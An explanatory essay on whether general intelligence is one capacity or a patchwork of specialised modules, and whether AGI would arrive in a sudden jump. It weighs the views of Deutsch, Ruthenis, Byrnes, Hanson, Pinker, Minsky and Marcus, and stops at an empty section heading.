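# Is General Intelligence One Thing or Many? The Case Against a Single Jump to General AI

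## What general intelligence, modules and a jump mean

General intelligence is the ability to do or learn a wide range of mental tasks. Humans have it to some degree, since the same person can learn to keep accounts and to argue a case in court. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that has general intelligence by some stated test, and the proposed tests differ a good deal. Researchers also disagree about how AI would come to have it. Some expect it to arrive suddenly, when a system gains a crucial capacity that soon brings most mental tasks within its reach. Others expect engineers to add abilities one at a time, such as translation, then programming, then the planning of experiments, with no particular day on which the system becomes general.

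In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun pointed out that people play chess badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search many lines of play. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all. Both observations are true, but LeCun was talking about how well people perform, and Hassabis about what a mind could learn with enough time and memory.

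### Four uses of "general intelligence"

The everyday use of "general intelligence" concerns breadth, meaning how many kinds of task a system can handle. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) sorts the published definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether the system can already do the tasks or can learn to do them. The second is which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. That gives eight possible meanings, and each still needs a pass mark. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, while OpenAI's definition of AGI concerns economically valuable work. A system with a great many trained skills but little ability to learn new ones could do well by OpenAI's definition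 and badly by Chollet's.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that the tasks humans can do are only a small part of what is possible, so nobody should call that range general. This seems fair as a point about the word, but it matters less for forecasting, because an AI with the full human range would change the world just as much whatever we called it.

A less general mind can also be more powerful. The 2014 essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with a toy example that uses invented numbers. It scores minds from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, then multiplies the three scores to get overall power. A mind that scores 10 on each has a power of 1,000, while a lopsided mind that scores 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, the lopsided mind gives more power for that effort.

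Psychologists use the phrase for a pattern in test scores. To see the pattern, take five people who sit three tests:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Ben | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Cara | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Dan | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Eve | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they move exactly in step, at 0 there is no straight-line tendency either way, and below 0 a high score on one test tends to go with a low score on the other. The formula is

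$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where x and y are a person's scores on the two tests and the barred letters are the averages. Every test here has an average of 30. On vocabulary the five people stand at −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 from that average, and on arithmetic at −10, 0, −20, 10 and 20. Multiplying the pairs and adding up gives 700. The bottom of the fraction comes to 1,000, so the correlation is 0.7. The other two pairs of tests also come out at 0.7. When every pair of tests correlates positively, as here, psychologists speak of a positive manifold.

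The first principal component combines each person's scores on several tests into one number. This number is a weighted sum, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. If the three tests in this table are put on a common scale, so that each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, their total variance is 3. The first principal component weights them equally, so it is proportional to the average of the rescaled scores. Its variance is 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4, or 80% of the total. The g factor is the single statistical dimension that best summarises scores across many mental tests, and the first principal component is a simple way of computing it.

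The remaining 20% is easy to overlook. Ann, Ben and Cara all average 20, so they all get the same score on the component, even though each of them scores higher than the other two on a different test.

The same arithmetic can be applied to AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score these systems. GSM8K, for instance, consists of arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval consists of programming tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats 39 AI models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. The method stops working for a benchmark once nearly all current models score close to the maximum, because the scores then vary too little to correlate with anything.

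"General intelligence" can also mean a mechanism that would explain the pattern. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a single capacity that would cause it. The table isn't enough to establish whether such a cause exists. Dan and Eve may have more of some capacity that all three tests draw on, but the marks would be the same if they had gone to better schools, or if a good vocabulary helped with the wording of arithmetic questions. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), lists comparable possibilities for people in general: people with different talents may marry each other, abilities may reinforce each other, or brains may differ in some overall chemical resource. The last of these is a single cause, but a chemical resource is very different from a general-purpose reasoning mechanism.

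Universality comes from the theory of computation. A system is universal for some class of problems if, given enough time and memory, it can handle every problem in the class. A pocket calculator performs a fixed list of operations, whereas a laptop can run any program. Hassabis had this in mind when he called the human brain and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any step-by-step procedure. The physicist David Deutsch uses the same idea to argue that general intelligence would arrive suddenly. The idea suits his argument because, in theory, a machine is either universal or not.

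Even a very simple system can qualify as a universal computer. The discussion of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, an essay that likens general intelligence to a universal computer, includes the example of Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells. Rule 110 is universal, but that doesn't make it useful for tasks such as planning a holiday. Defenders of the comparison therefore require a system to be universal in how it manipulates a particular kind of representation, not just universal in some part. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even if brains are roughly universal, finite memory, time and attention leave people able to handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. Hassabis had already granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, so the remaining dispute is about how much an ability in principle tells us about practice.

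### Modules and kludges

In the toolbox picture, each tool is a module, meaning a part of a mind or program that specialises in one kind of task and is partly independent of the rest. Writers use the word for a region of the brain, a component of software, and sometimes, loosely, an ability such as arithmetic. The loose use causes the most confusion, because a system can do arithmetic without having a separate part for it.

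If a chatbot passes its sums to a calculator program, the calculator is a module in the plainest sense, because deleting it would impair the chatbot's arithmetic but not its conversation. A chatbot that works out sums within its own neural network has the same ability, but only experiments on the network can show whether a separable part of it does the arithmetic. Brain injuries provide a natural version of the deletion test. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces while their other abilities stay normal, which is evidence that face recognition is a separable function. This does not show that one patch of tissue only recognises faces, since one circuit can serve several functions.

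The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book started the modern debate, had a stricter idea of a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module, which include speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. The most important is that a module cannot use information from the rest of the mind. For example, in one visual illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language worked this way but that reasoning did not, because anything a person knows might bear on what to believe next. His view of the mind therefore combines specialised modules with a more general capacity for reasoning.

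Later writers relaxed the requirements. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), drop the checklist and define modules by their specialised function, however they work inside. They compare modules to organs such as skin and the liver, which each have a function but can't both be described by one list of design features. The drawback is that this definition is so broad that almost everyone can accept it. Barrett and Kurzban think it unhelpful to ask whether a given system "is or is not" modular. For forecasting, the useful question is how independent the parts are, and in particular whether someone can improve or add one without disturbing the others.

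A kludge is a working but inelegant design, built up by adding to what was already there. The human eye is a standard example, because its light-sensitive cells sit behind their own wiring, which has to exit through a gap that creates a blind spot. A mind could consist of many specialised parts and still be a kludge, if the parts depend on each other in ways nobody planned. Such a mind would be a poor toolbox, because nobody could count on being able to add its parts one at a time.

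### What counts as a jump

A jump is a large gain in general ability over a short time, far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures sudden advances by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. If a chess rating had been climbing by 50 points a year and one new program added 250, the advance would be worth five years. AI Impacts gives a real example from 2007, when the ratings of chess programs advanced by a little over five years' worth of progress. The method doesn't work when a measure starts from zero, because the first unit then counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts treats those cases separately.

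Whether progress looks like a jump depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 earns a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the growth rate is the same in both years. For this reason, some forecasters prefer to tie their claims to a quantity outside the AI itself. Paul Christiano, a researcher who expects gradual progress, predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

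AI that helps to build better AI could also produce a jump in the sense used here, even if no single advance departed sharply from the earlier trend. Each step might be only slightly quicker than the last, but the result would still count as a jump if the steps came fast enough to leave that trend far behind.

### One or many, sudden or gradual

Whether intelligence is one capacity or many is a question about structure, and whether it arrives suddenly is a question about timing. All four combinations of answers are coherent:

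| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| One capacity | A team finds the key to thinking in general, and its system soon outstrips every other | Researchers have the key idea early, but computing power becomes affordable only slowly |
| Many abilities | Everything is in place except one small part, and adding it makes the whole machine work | Small improvements to many separate skills pile up |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, is at the top left. He compares the first truly intelligent machine to the first nuclear bomb, which had no slightly worse nuclear bomb before it. Hanson is at the bottom right. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he says that powerful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

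The other two combinations get less attention. The wiki entry *Secret sauce for intelligence* describes how a single key idea could still produce gradual progress if hardware is the bottleneck. AI Impacts adds that deep learning may already be the crucial method, in which case much of the remaining work is running it on more and better machines. The companion entry *Missing gear for intelligence* gives the clearest picture of how many parts could end in a sudden jump. A machine that lacks one small gear may do nothing useful, then work fully once the gear is fitted, even though fitting it is no great breakthrough. Something similar could happen with driving. A car must reach a minimum standard at every part of the job before it can do without a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts, such as spotting bicycles.

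A jump to general AI would be more plausible if general intelligence were a single undiscovered capacity than if it were a large set of independent skills. But either conclusion also requires an assumption about what AI still lacks and how quickly developers can supply it.

Whether general intelligence is one capacity and whether it will arrive suddenly are separate questions, but they became entangled partly because Hanson and Yudkowsky, who argued about them first, disagreed on both. They debated the future of AI on a shared blog in late 2008, and evidence for one capacity seemed to be evidence for suddenness as well. After a rematch before a live audience in 2011, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general would be. Christiano argued for a gradual transition in 2018 but still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. LeCun's 2025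 position separates the two questions again. He denies that general intelligence exists and also calls forecasts of AGI within a year or two delusional, but The Decoder reports that he holds the second opinion for a separate reason, which is that he thinks language models cannot cope with the complexity of the real world.

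## The case for one general capacity that arrives all at once

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, expects AI to gain general intelligence the way some earlier inventions became universal. One of the examples in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* is written numbers. Roman numerals need a new symbol whenever the numbers get much larger. Under the usual rule that no symbol appears more than three times in a row, the largest number the seven letters can express is MMMCMXCIX, or 3,999. The Indian system that most of the world now uses has only ten symbols, but the value of each depends on its position, so people can write any whole number with it. This small change in the rules removed the limit completely. Deutsch thinks inventors usually reach universality like this, while trying to solve a more modest problem.

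Computers are his other main example. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine in the 1820s to calculate mathematical tables, and it could do nothing else. His later Analytical Engine would have followed instructions on punched cards, and with enough memory it could have carried out any computation. Babbage planned to build both from the same sort of gears.

### Deutsch's jump to universality

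Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. He thinks this ability is all or nothing, so AI with general intelligence should come in a "jump to universality" from something much weaker. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he applies this to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a person by talking to it. A program may imitate people better and keep the judge unsure for longer, but Deutsch sees no reason to think this brings it closer to being a person. He also doesn't think developers can reach generality by adding more and more fixed functions.

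He even thinks that ordinary progress in AI leads away from general intelligence. Since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved chess programs by confining the search more and more to moves likely to win. A thinking player can also aim for an interesting position instead of a win, or invent a different game. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, summarizes one point from a Deutsch talk as "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI", where AGI means a program that can create new explanations.

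In Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that brains, chess engines and language models are all equal as hardware, because nothing can compute more than a universal Turing machine. They differ in their programs, and nobody yet understands the kind of program that thinks. He therefore expects the first sign of AGI to be a published theory of what general intelligence is, rather than an impressive machine.

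Human history looks like a problem for this view, because our ancestors invented very little during the hundreds of thousands of years when they would have been universal explainers. Deutsch answers that creativity evolved for copying other people. To learn fire-making from someone, a child has to guess what each step is for, and that takes the same ability as inventing something new. He argues that early societies used this ability to pass on their customs and suppressed new ideas. If he is right, the only jump to general intelligence we know of had almost no visible effect for a very long time. Deutsch doesn't expect AGI to leave people behind either. He compares its benefits to those of having more people, and points out that humans can use faster computers too.

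Deutsch gives a reason to look for a threshold, but he doesn't show that there is one. His analogy with number systems is weaker than it looks. Ten digits and a rule about position can express every whole number, but they can't express one third without a further rule. A system is universal only for some class of things, and Deutsch's argument requires explanations to form a class with a sharp threshold. Also, a universal computer runs any program that someone gives it, whereas an explainer has to come up with the explanation. We can easily imagine an explainer that does well in some subjects and makes no progress in others.

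### A property with nothing in between

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, similarly argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Ruthenis offers two mathematical examples to make this more plausible. One is Turing-completeness, the universality that general-purpose computers have. A system that falls just short of it can never perform some computations, however long it runs. The other is probability theory, where a few reasonable requirements, such as that two valid ways of reaching a conclusion must agree, determine the rules for reasoning with degrees of belief. There may likewise be only one correct way to be generally intelligent.

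However, neither example has both of the features that Ruthenis needs. Turing-completeness is all or nothing, but engineers can achieve it in many different ways. Probability theory has one correct set of rules, but real reasoners approximate them, some more closely than others, because exact calculation usually takes too long.

Ruthenis also has a more direct argument. Any mind is much smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to work with summaries. We think of a ball as one object rather than a cloud of particles, and of a mass of traders as a market. Markets and balls follow different rules, and nobody knows in advance what the next useful summary will look like. A mind that can cope anywhere must therefore be able to model any kind of object, and to plan with a new concept as soon as it has one.

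In the discussion below the essay, Ruthenis illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. Suppose you have forgotten the game, and someone tells you the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play against a machine that moves at random. You would probably notice that the centre square is valuable before playing a single game, even in your head. Ruthenis thinks a mind without the general capacity would need practice to find this out. On this account, the language models of 2023 had a huge number of templates but couldn't develop new kinds of template for themselves. They could treat a nonsense word as the name of a variable because they already had a template for variables.

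Ruthenis cautions that the internal change may come before the visible one. When the general component first forms, it may have little computing power, and the system's older habits may often override it. Humans with modern brains spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they built civilisations. Ruthenis expects the delay to be much shorter in AI, because developers already train models with far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence would need. Ruthenis compares the process to "grokking", where a neural network gradually builds a mechanism during training and then improves abruptly once the mechanism is complete.

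The caveat makes the view hard to test. Ruthenis grants that a weak general intelligence would behave much like a very large stock of templates, so steady progress can't refute the theory until quite late. Progress could also look sudden without any binary property. One reader of the essay suggests comparing intelligence to the sum of a geometric series:

$$a + ar + ar^2 + ar^3 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

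When r is 0.5, the total is 2a. It rises to 5a at 0.8 and 10a at 0.9, and becomes infinite once r reaches 1. If r stood for some quality of a mind that improved at a steady rate, the results would be modest for a long time and then rise very sharply. The mind would cross a dramatic threshold without gaining any new component.

### A learning algorithm that nobody has found

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks the single capacity is a learning algorithm. By his test, an AGI should be able to do things like write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year, all without human help. He reasons that some algorithm can do this because some people can. Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as more or less one learning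 algorithm repeated throughout, though neuroscientists disagree about this. He points out that humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

His forecasts are much more specific than Deutsch's. He expects that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, making it better than humans at essentially everything will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. The minimum is zero because a single training run might pass both points. He guesses that a human-level system could learn and run on something like one gaming graphics card. These forecasts don't depend on AI improving itself, though he thinks self-improvement could shorten the process a little.

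The speed comes from how such a system would learn. Language models learn by imitating human text, which makes them useful early. But Byrnes thinks this gives them little to build on beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from its own experience. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but going well beyond it took little extra work. Developers could also give the system more artificial neurons, run it faster and make copies of it.

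Paul Christiano usually objects to this kind of story by arguing that if a far better method existed, someone would probably have found a clumsy version of it already. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely get sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. These show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time. But Byrnes also needs an enormous increase in power over a short period, and only the chain reaction involved one.

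Byrnes asks people who expect gradual progress what bottleneck would let the new AI do impressive things but still keep it below the superhuman level after hundreds of person-years of work. One possible bottleneck is experience. AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, but nobody can simulate a company's customers that well. Similarly, Deutsch points out in the Sana interview that if an astronomer has to wait three years for a satellite to collect data, a faster computer won't shorten the wait. The need for experience would slow an AI more at running companies than at pure mathematics.

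In a later post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes explains why he thinks language models can't acquire this capacity. He imagines training one on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it a linear algebra textbook. A human student would need weeks to learn the material, and her brain would change as she learned. The model's internal settings stay fixed while it reads. For each piece of text it produces, it has to make sense of the whole book again in a limited number of processing steps, which are too few for ideas that build on one another so deeply. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail on hard questions that the book doesn't answer directly.

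A commenter replies that the model could write itself notes explaining each idea in the form easiest for it to read, and that further training could make it better at this. Byrnes answers that the notes would just be more textbook material. He acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment. It would be well worth running, because it would test the supposed missing capacity much more directly than another benchmark could.

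### From universality in principle to ability in practice

Hassabis also relied on Turing machines in his exchange with LeCun. The Decoder reports that he accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" and said that the architecture of a general system such as the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

Hassabis was defending generality, and his argument does not imply a jump. In remarks published by CMSWire, he says that large foundation models (broadly trained systems such as today's language models) will be a key component of AGI, but that it will probably also need one or two more big innovations. He therefore expects AGI to grow out of present systems, while Deutsch and Byrnes expect it to come from a different kind of program.

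The Turing-machine argument also proves less than it seems to. On Deutsch's own account, the hardware that runs a chess engine is universal too. And a universal machine can still be too slow to be useful. If you carried out a computer program by hand, at one step a second, for eight hours a day over fifty years, you would complete about 526 million steps. A processor that performs a billion steps a second would need about half a second. You could in principle run the same programs as the processor, but you would never finish most of the useful ones.

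Deutsch replies that technology can make up for limits of speed and memory, and that people have extended their minds this way since they invented writing. This works well for storing information, but understanding is harder to write down. For example, a clerk could calculate every step of a weather forecast by hand without knowing that a storm was coming.

Ruthenis's better answer is that people turn long calculations into simpler concepts. A meteorologist thinks about fronts and pressure systems, not billions of separate numbers. But this works only if a process has a useful summary, and some may not. In the Sana interview, Gustav Söderström of Spotify raised this possibility with Deutsch, crediting it to the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Deutsch again pointed to pencil, paper and computers. He added that the parts of the universe we can't yet reach, unlike people, are crude and simple. That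 is a reasonable guess about stars, but it doesn't follow from the theory of computation.

Differences between people raise another difficulty. When Deutsch appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host cited a survey in which 21–24% of Americans had the lowest level of literacy and could not, for example, add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. If everyone is a universal explainer, the gap between these people and those who can explain it must come from things like speed, memory, education and interest. That may be true, but these things would then determine almost everything about what a person can do, and they all come in degrees.

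A critic in the discussion of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* asks where the threshold is supposed to be. If it lies in the basic architecture, ordinary computers crossed it decades ago, and many animals probably have too. If it lies in the method of planning, researchers have already described fully general planners, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings. But AIXI would need unlimited computing power, and the critic knows of no practical version that has brought a comparable improvement in results. The last possibility is knowledge. Humans have far more of it than other animals, but they built it up gradually through language and culture.

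Ruthenis replies that the threshold is the ability both to form new concepts and to plan with them immediately. If humans weren't fully general, Ruthenis would expect animals to succeed through plans that people could never understand. This position is coherent, but the mathematical analogy now gives it little support. Turing-completeness has a sharp boundary that mathematicians can prove, but whether the ability to use new concepts has one is a question for psychology and experiments on AI.

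### Language models and the theorems of 2026

Deutsch likes language models. In the Sana interview he says that he writes perhaps twice as fast with them and that they are going in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he has also accepted a test from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that could prove him wrong. Deutsch would be convinced if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the solution. The choice of problem matters to him because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing what to pursue.

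AI systems have since done some of the hardest mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's language model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

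Deutsch's theory can accommodate this fairly easily. The Riemann hypothesis was already a famous problem, and a computer could check every step of the proof, so the goal was fixed in advance, as it is in chess. Altman's test also requires a reason for choosing the problem. But by this standard, an AI could solve every famous problem that people gave it and be no closer to general intelligence. Deutsch may be right about what thinking is, but his definition would then be a poor guide to when AI will transform science.

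The proofs are a bigger problem for Ruthenis. The 2023 essay cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs as evidence that language models weren't generally intelligent, and argued that an AI without general intelligence wouldn't produce new research results. At least one of these positions now has to change. If current models have crossed the threshold, their abilities should be rising steeply in every field, or soon will be. If they haven't, then a system can settle some of the deepest questions in mathematics without general intelligence. The essay also names inventing a new field of science as definitive proof, and a defender could still call that the real test, but then the general capacity would explain much less.

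In 2025, Byrnes pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and suggested that a simple core of intelligence might stay hidden for just as long. A language model, the kind of AI he considers the wrong route to general intelligence, later helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

*Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes's companion post, uses partly invented figures to explain how language models do mathematics. In its example, a model's chance of writing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after the model has learned to imitate text, and 30% after further training that rewards correct answers and good behaviour. The first increase takes about 156 doublings, and the second takes only about 8. Imitation therefore accounts for roughly 95% of the doublings, which is why he thinks of the later training as selecting among patterns that the model already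 has.

This is harder to believe of a theorem that no human had proved, though a new proof can still be a new combination of known ideas. Byrnes says that his rule might stop holding if developers greatly expand the later training. He thinks language models are good at using concepts from their training data but bad at inventing new ones. If the proofs of 2026 contain new concepts and go on to build on them, he loses his main reason for thinking that language models will stall. He could still be right that a much more efficient learning algorithm exists, since human mathematicians learn their subject from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs.

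## The case that intelligence is a patchwork of specialised abilities

Robin Hanson doesn't think intelligence has a core for anyone to find. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he responds to *Superintelligence*, a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how a single AI project might come to dominate the world. Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. On this definition, intelligence summarises many abilities, as a country's average income summarises many incomes.

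### Hanson's thousands of modules

Hanson thinks evolution has filled human brains with modules that are good at particular jobs, and that most tasks use many modules together. Programmers have spent decades building comparable libraries of software. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so one that far outperforms people across that range needs thousands of much better ones. In Bostrom's scenario, one project manages this within weeks or months, while the rest of the world, with vastly more people and money, is trying to do the same. Hanson can't see how, because there is "no one place to improve" such a system.

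Hanson asks us to imagine someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called industry is coming, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who invents an industry, forges it, and uses it to make the whole town submit to him. But industry took thousands of inventions, and it operates in thousands of places. Hanson thinks that people who expect one project to invent superintelligence are making the same mistake.

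If a system's overall ability is the average of 1,000 equally important modules, doubling the quality of one module raises the average by only 0.1%. This assumes that the modules are separate. If one of them is for learning, a better version of it might improve the other 999. Hanson replies that learning is a patchwork too, so a project would have to get much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. This is his main disagreement with Byrnes, who thinks one learning algorithm produces most of a system's ability.

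Hanson's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of tools. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he says that most of the value of tools in industry, schools and firms lies in the many specific ones. Progress also tends to be spread out. The performance of the best locomotive, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Even a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works. A commenter on the 2014 post offers the shipping container as a counterexample, because a simple metal box reorganised world trade when ships, trucks and ports already existed. But containers also needed new cranes, redesigned ships and agreed sizes, so the example supports Hanson's view more than the commenter's.

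Hanson suspects that people expect intelligence to have a simple core because they think of it as something brilliant academics have. They assume that the mathematician John von Neumann, for example, was better than others at about five deep things rather than 100,000 small ones.

He also makes a point about computer code that bears on Byrnes's main evidence, the apparent uniformity of the cortex. A program with 100,000 lines may spend 90% of its time running just 100 of them. A brain runs its processes in parallel, so in a brain those 100 lines would take up 90% of the volume. A scientist could then understand 90% of the brain as one simple structure and still know very little about how the whole works. A uniform appearance is therefore weak evidence against a mass of hidden detail in the brain, though this argument doesn't show that such detail exists.

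The argument depends heavily on past experience of AI. Hanson was an AI researcher for nine years and never saw one reasonable architecture (the overall plan of a system) do hugely better than another. This is the first of fifteen reasons he gives in his book *The Age of Em* to doubt a sudden explosion of intelligence in one project. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage. A reader complains that the works Hanson cites don't support such confident claims, and Muehlhauser agrees.

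Hanson told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if he saw big single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. A better architecture that improved performance by 10% would hardly affect his view, but one that improved it by a factor of 100 could suddenly put one team far ahead of the others. In the same interview he put human-level AI at least a century away, which is very hard to defend after the mathematical proofs of 2026. But he based that forecast largely on how slowly AI researchers said their own fields were moving, so he could still be right about the modules even if he is wrong about the date.

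The one exception to Hanson's gradual picture is brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. He finds a sudden gain plausible there because a copy wouldn't be much use until it fully worked, and it would then have all the brain's modules at once.

### Horsepower, agents and kludges

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that the g factor is real but denies that it is a mechanism. He likens it to horsepower, which is a meaningful way to compare cars but doesn't explain how they move. In his view, g combines many influences on how efficiently a brain works, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals. Hanson goes further and says that even unrelated modules would produce a g factor if most tasks used many of them.

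The comparison with horsepower is a good one, but it only partly supports the patchwork view. Horsepower isn't a mechanism, but a car's engine is, and a more powerful engine improves the car's acceleration, towing and performance on hills. Pinker therefore also needs to show that g has many causes rather than a single underlying mechanism, and the analogy can't show that.

Pinker also argues from his definition of intelligence as the use of information to reach a goal in some environment. A basketball strategy may be clever for a team that wants to win and stupid for a team that has taken a bribe to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring better and better gadgets but no all-purpose "wonder algorithm". But one coach could work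 out good strategies for all four situations, so we can't infer the number of mechanisms from the number of problems they solve.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came to the patchwork view by trying to build a robot. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert wanted a robot with a camera and mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, recounts that the work took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to see. Minsky concluded that "no single method ever worked well by itself".

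Minsky turned this into a theory of the human mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Its chapter *The World of Blocks* describes a child building a tower. A mental process called Builder controls the task. It uses Add to put another block on top, and Add uses Find to locate a block and other processes to move it into place. Find has to avoid blocks that are already holding up the tower. Minsky calls these processes agents, and he insists that none of them may be intelligent, since otherwise the theory would be like the fake chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Adults think building a tower is common sense only because they have forgotten learning the dozens of skills involved.

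Minsky also explains why a mind built like this would be reliable. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he writes that "there is no trick" behind our intelligence. People have many imperfect methods for each kind of goal and switch to another when one fails, whereas a mind with a single perfect method would have no backup.

Minsky is surely right that intelligence must come from unintelligent parts, but that would also be true if intelligence were one general capacity. A laptop's processor consists of mindless switches, and it can still run any program. The patchwork view also requires the parts to specialise in different tasks, and Minsky's main evidence for that is the robot. His team had to write each of its skills by hand, whereas developers now train large neural networks that learn many skills by one method. The theory has also had little testing as an engineering plan.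 Singh notes that few people have tried to implement much of it, partly because Minsky presents it in fragments.

The psychologist Gary Marcus emphasises how badly the mind's parts fit together. His 2008 book *Kluge* argues that evolution made the human mind a kludge, and his best-known example is memory. A computer stores each item at a known address and can go straight to it. Marcus (2011) explains in *Cognitive Humility* that people have no such addresses and have to retrieve memories through cues. We can recognise classmates in a school photograph decades later and still forget what we had for breakfast yesterday.

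Context-dependent memory would matter for general intelligence if it kept knowledge stuck in the setting where we learned it. Marcus thinks it does, and says that what children learn in school tends to stay in school. He cites a 1975 experiment in which divers who had learned words underwater remembered them better underwater than on land. But when Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, repeated it with sixteen divers in a heated pool, being in the same place didn't help. The divers remembered words they had learned underwater better on land. The replication differed from the original in some ways, including the presence of a television crew, and other research does find that setting affects memory. But Murre describes the effect as rather weak in many circumstances, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is too small to suggest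 that people can use knowledge only in the setting where they learned it.

*Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, a review of the book, points out that an apparent flaw in the mind could be a useful adaptation, a trade-off, or something that worked well in the past but doesn't suit modern life, rather than a kludge. For instance, the psychologist Jeffrey Elman found in 1993 that a neural network learned grammar better when he limited its memory at first. Perhaps forgetting details helps people notice general patterns. Even if human memory is a kludge, it is still general-purpose, because we use it for cooking, law and chess alike.

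### Chess and human blind spots

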